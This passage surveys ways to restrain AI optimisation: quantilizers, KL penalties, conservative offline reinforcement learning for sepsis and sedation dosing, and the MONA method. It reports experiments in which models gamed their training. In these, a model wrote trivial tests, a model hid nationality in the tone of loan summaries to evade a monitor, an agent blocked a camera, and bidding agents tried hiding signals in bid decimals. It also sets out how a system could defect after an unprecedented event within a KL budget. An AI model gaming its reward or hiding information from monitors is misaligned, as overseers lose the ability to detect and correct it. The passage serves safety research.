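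Gamble and Gao write that they kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. They don't say how much they gave up. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Data Centre Magazine (2026) credits Google's use of DeepMind's networks since 2016 with a 40% cut in cooling energy. It doesn't explain how the cut was measured, so the higher figure is not evidence that wider limits produced further savings.

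Cooling suits this design because operators know the dangers, sensors detect them within minutes, and the old rules can take over. The design is harder to apply in a hospital, which can't switch a patient to a neutral state, or to a general-purpose agent, which can cause harm in too many ways for anyone to write a complete list of limits.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a design that doesn't require such a list. Her system, called a quantilizer, starts from a trusted source of actions, such as a model of what a careful person would do. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its objective and draws one at random from the best fraction q. Within that fraction, it keeps the source's proportions, so an action that people choose twice as often as another is twice as likely to be drawn.

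Suppose a company asks a program to cut a factory's costs, and the program knows how often human managers choose each of four options:

| Option | Estimated saving | Human managers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off idle machines | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Renegotiate with suppliers | 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Change suppliers | 5 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
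| Stop safety inspections | 9 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Average saving | | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 9.0 |

The objective measures only money, so a program that maximises it always takes the dangerous option of stopping the inspections. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer saves two and a half times as much as the managers do and rarely stops the inspections. Reducing q to 0.01 raises the average saving only slightly but makes the quantilizer ten times as likely to stop them.

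Taylor's guarantee follows from how the quantilizer chooses. It discards all but a fraction q of the source's probability and scales up the rest by 1/q so that the total is 100% again. If D(a) is the probability that the source takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each action does and adding up over all actions gives

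expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the source.

With q = 0.1, a disaster that the source would cause once in 10,000 decisions happens at most once in 1,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful and the objective ranks the harmful ones highest. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

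The limit also applies to good actions, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose a 1-in-10,000 move like AlphaGo's move 37 at most once in 100 times, however highly it rated the move. To play it every time, the quantilizer would need a q of 1 in 10,000, and the bound in the example above would then no longer rule out a 100% chance of disaster.

MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of Simon's satisficing. A familiar objection to satisficing is that a system told to do well enough might build a second system that maximises, because that would easily meet the target. A quantilizer would rarely do this if the people it imitates would rarely do it.

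### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

A quantilizer's guarantee gives little protection if the source it samples from often does harm. It also assumes that the effects missing from the objective can be bad but not good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where they can be either. Ordinary human actions may have large benefits that nobody wrote into the objective, and these may offset people's occasional mistakes. A quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the mistakes. If the missing effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

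The bound also covers only a single choice. Suppose a harmful plan has three steps, and a person would take each step once in 100 times and so complete the plan once in a million. A quantilizer that applied q = 0.1 at every step could take each step once in ten times and complete the plan once in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the human risk rather than ten times. Quantilizing complete plans would avoid this, but the designer would need to know how likely people are to follow each long plan. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

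In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant described training a quantilizer as an open problem. A simple way to approximate one is to draw ten actions from a model of human behaviour and take the one that scores best. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it is under the model, because an action must be among the ten to be chosen. But this only limits departure from the model, which may not imitate people accurately.

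Carey tested approximate quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed objectives. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its objective rewarded leaning forward. In another, a pinball program could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human play that scored best on the flawed objective.

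Programs that simply maximised the objective exploited its flaws in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers by the designer's real standard. But in two of the games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than a program that imitated all the human players. They clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at the strictest setting, q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where they did not beat imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilizing "outperforms baselines on these tasks" therefore overstates the results.

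### A penalty for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models often use a softer limit. They first train a model to predict human text, and then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score better. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to produce bad answers that score well. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty when the new model departs from the original one, called the reference model. Training then maximises

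average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

KL = sum over answers of [new probability × log(new probability ÷ reference probability)].

KL is zero if the two models behave identically, and it is large if the new model often gives answers that the reference model rarely would. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of this training:

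new probability is proportional to reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, one of which is a trick that fools the scorer:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 90% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 0.1% |
| Unusual but good | 2 | 9.99% | 23.1% | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Trick | 5 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 15.4% | 99.3% |

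With a strong KL penalty, the model gives the unusual but good answer more often and rarely uses the trick. If the penalty is a quarter as strong, the model uses the trick almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could never use the trick more than 0.1% of the time, but the KL penalty sets no such limit. Under the KL penalty, how often the model uses the trick depends on how much the scorer overrates it, which the developer doesn't know.

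A developer can instead set a fixed limit on the model's KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model takes an action with probability p, taking that action every time gives a divergence of log(1/p). This is about 9.2 for a move that people play once in 10,000 times, so a model with a limit of 10 could play AlphaGo's move 37 every time. It could also always take a disastrous action that has the same probability under the reference model.

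The penalty is infinite if the system even occasionally does something the reference model would never do. But this is only useful if the reference model assigns zero probability to the things that people would never do.

### Why the penalty can fail in unfamiliar situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reference model usually can't firmly rule out an action. Suppose trusted people would never take a certain action, but the model is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. A system can then take the action 1% of the time without penalty, because its behavior matches the reference model.

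The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where a careful imitator must be uncertain about how people would act. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the records of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program might be "act like a careful person", and another might be "act like a careful person until a certain event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward". If the event has never happened, both programs fit the records equally well.

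The second program is longer, so the imitator gives it less weight. But if it takes only ten extra bits to write down, it still gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. A system trained for reward could wait for the event and then follow the second program. This would use about 6.9 nats of its KL budget (the natural logarithm of 1,024) and almost nothing after that, whatever the program did.

More data would help, but extremely slowly. As records accumulate, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, though some still happen for the first time. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

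No one can build the idealised imitator, so the proof doesn't establish that real models fail in this way. To look for something similar, the team trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. The teacher's reward depended on how positive an automatic scorer rated the student's replies. The teacher's KL budget was 10 or 20 for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

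The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scorer rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so continuing it used little of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it rated the original model's teaching above that of the trained teachers 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20.

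A budget of 10 lets a trained model always do something that the reference model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," so the trained teacher probably departed further from human behaviour than its budget was meant to allow. A developer who looked only at the average might not notice, because a budget of 10 averages only 0.04 per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 they made it more common.

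The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues argue that strategies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, which would make it hard for an imitator to rule them out. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so this part of the theory remains untested. The experiment was also small. The team trained seven teachers and left one out because it had not learned well.

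One proposed design is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. Suppose one model predicts that a person would take the ordinary action 90% of the time and a strange one 10%, while another predicts that the person would always take the ordinary one. The imitator then takes the ordinary action 90% of the time, never takes the strange one, and asks a human what to do the remaining 10% of the time. If the true model of human behaviour is in the set, a system that keeps its KL divergence from this imitator within a given limit also keeps its divergence from real people within that limit.

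The theory shows that requests for help become rare over time. But the method needs people who are available to answer, and nobody knew how to build a practical version when the paper came out. The method also excludes any novel option that, according to even one plausible model, a person would never choose.

### Marking down treatments with little evidence

An imitator can ask a person for help, but a system that learns only from old records can't check an action. If it overestimates a treatment that doctors rarely gave, nothing corrects the mistake. The AI Clinician guarded against this by ignoring any transition with fewer than five examples. Newer methods instead reduce the estimated value of actions that have little support in the records.

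Conservative Q-learning lowers the values it assigns to actions that are missing from the records. It takes a lot of computing power because it has to examine such actions throughout training. Implicit Q-learning needs less computing power because it evaluates only recorded actions, but it may end up merely copying the doctors whose decisions were recorded.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, added a penalty to implicit Q-learning. For each recorded decision, a program measures how far the combination of patient and treatment is, on average, from the ten most similar combinations in the data. The 30% with the closest matches get no penalty. For the rest,

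adjusted reward = reward − λ × distance beyond the safe level,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and increases with the distance.

Wanjari first tested the method on three simulated robots. A hopping robot's score rose from 80 to 99, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while two other robots performed about as well as before. He then applied it to sepsis records, with the same 25 possible treatments as the AI Clinician:

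| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors, all decisions | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with doctors, last few decisions | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| System's own estimate of its advantage over doctors | −0.017 | 0.014 |
| Average departure from doctors' vasopressor doses | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The paper's abstract emphasises the 86.4%, but agreement over all decisions fell, and vasopressor doses moved further from the doctors'. Agreement at the end of treatment is also hard to interpret, because it includes the last decisions before a patient died. The system's estimated advantage is weak evidence too, as the stroke study found for similar estimates. These measures can't show whether more patients would survive, whereas improvements in the robots' hopping could be measured directly.

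The system also penalizes ordinary treatments when the patient is unusual, because the distance combines the patient's condition with the treatment. These may be the patients for whom doctors most need help.

Keeping a system close to doctors' practice can't make up for a poor objective. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used records of 47,144 intensive care stays to train two policies for dosing painkillers and sedatives. Training penalized both policies for departing from the doses that doctors gave. The first policy was trained only to reduce pain, while the second was also trained to prevent deaths up to 30 days after discharge.

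Patients tended to have less pain when their doctors' doses were closer to those either policy recommended. But patients whose doses were closer to the first policy's were somewhat more likely to die (a correlation of 0.12), while those whose doses were closer to the second's were less likely to die (−0.32). Confounding could explain both correlations, because the two policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, who are the most likely to die anyway. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a policy is safe because it stays near current practice.

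### MONA: approving one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) criticise the KL penalty for a similar reason. They argue that distance from a reference model does not directly measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Their alternative, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), lets a system take unusual steps if an overseer (a person or another model) expects them to be useful. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it.

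Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA replaces the second part with the overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval.

The overseer judges how much a step will help later without seeing what actually happens. The system therefore gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later reward, unless the overseer thinks the step is a good idea.

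In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. An automatic judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code then earns 1 point on easy tests but 0.7 on thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests by 2 points to 1.7. Under MONA, the choice of tests earns 1 point either way, so training gives the model no incentive to write easy ones.

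After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA received the same feedback at each step. It earned a lower reward in training but did better on separate, thorough tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

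The model with ordinary training scored higher than that, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant and then rejecting the English one. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

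In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in code, so the monitor does not fully explain this behavior. They suspect that earlier training had already made the model less likely to mention nationality openly. In credit scoring, a lender could read such a summary, find no sign of discrimination and still refuse people because of their nationality.

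In the third experiment, a simple program on a four-by-four grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the program could block the camera with one box and then push in both for double the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original team's data, that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time, while training with MONA never did and led to the task being completed as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected a program that initially used the trick every time.

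In a fourth experiment, two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways to coordinate, including hiding information in the decimals of their bids, but went back to competing. Since ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

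### What MONA loses and what it still allows

A system trained with MONA misses plans whose early steps make sense only to someone who can foresee the result. Farquhar and colleagues think that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way, because its purpose surprised experts. The system could learn AlphaZero's bishop detour only if the overseer saw why provoking the pawn was worth a move.

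MONA can nevertheless do better than imitation. If the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible step, the system can always pick the best step and do at least as well as the expert. People can also recognise good steps they would not have thought of, so the system can find novel options as long as someone can see their value in advance.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also learn to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Designers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

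The protection also depends on how the overseer judges the system's actions. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary. The system being trained then learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. Using a prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward without reporting that anything was wrong. An overseer who uses better forecasts to approve more ambitious plans may therefore allow the cheating to return.

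In the grid experiment, the original team calculated approval from a perfect solution, which real overseers don't have. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples. The best version never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little to either complete the task or block the camera. Longer training could restore its ability to do the task, bring back the camera blocking, or both.

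Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that argument, since no sensible overseer would have approved the steps OpenAI's agents took. But there were far too many agents for people to judge every step, so other AI models would have to do most of the approving.
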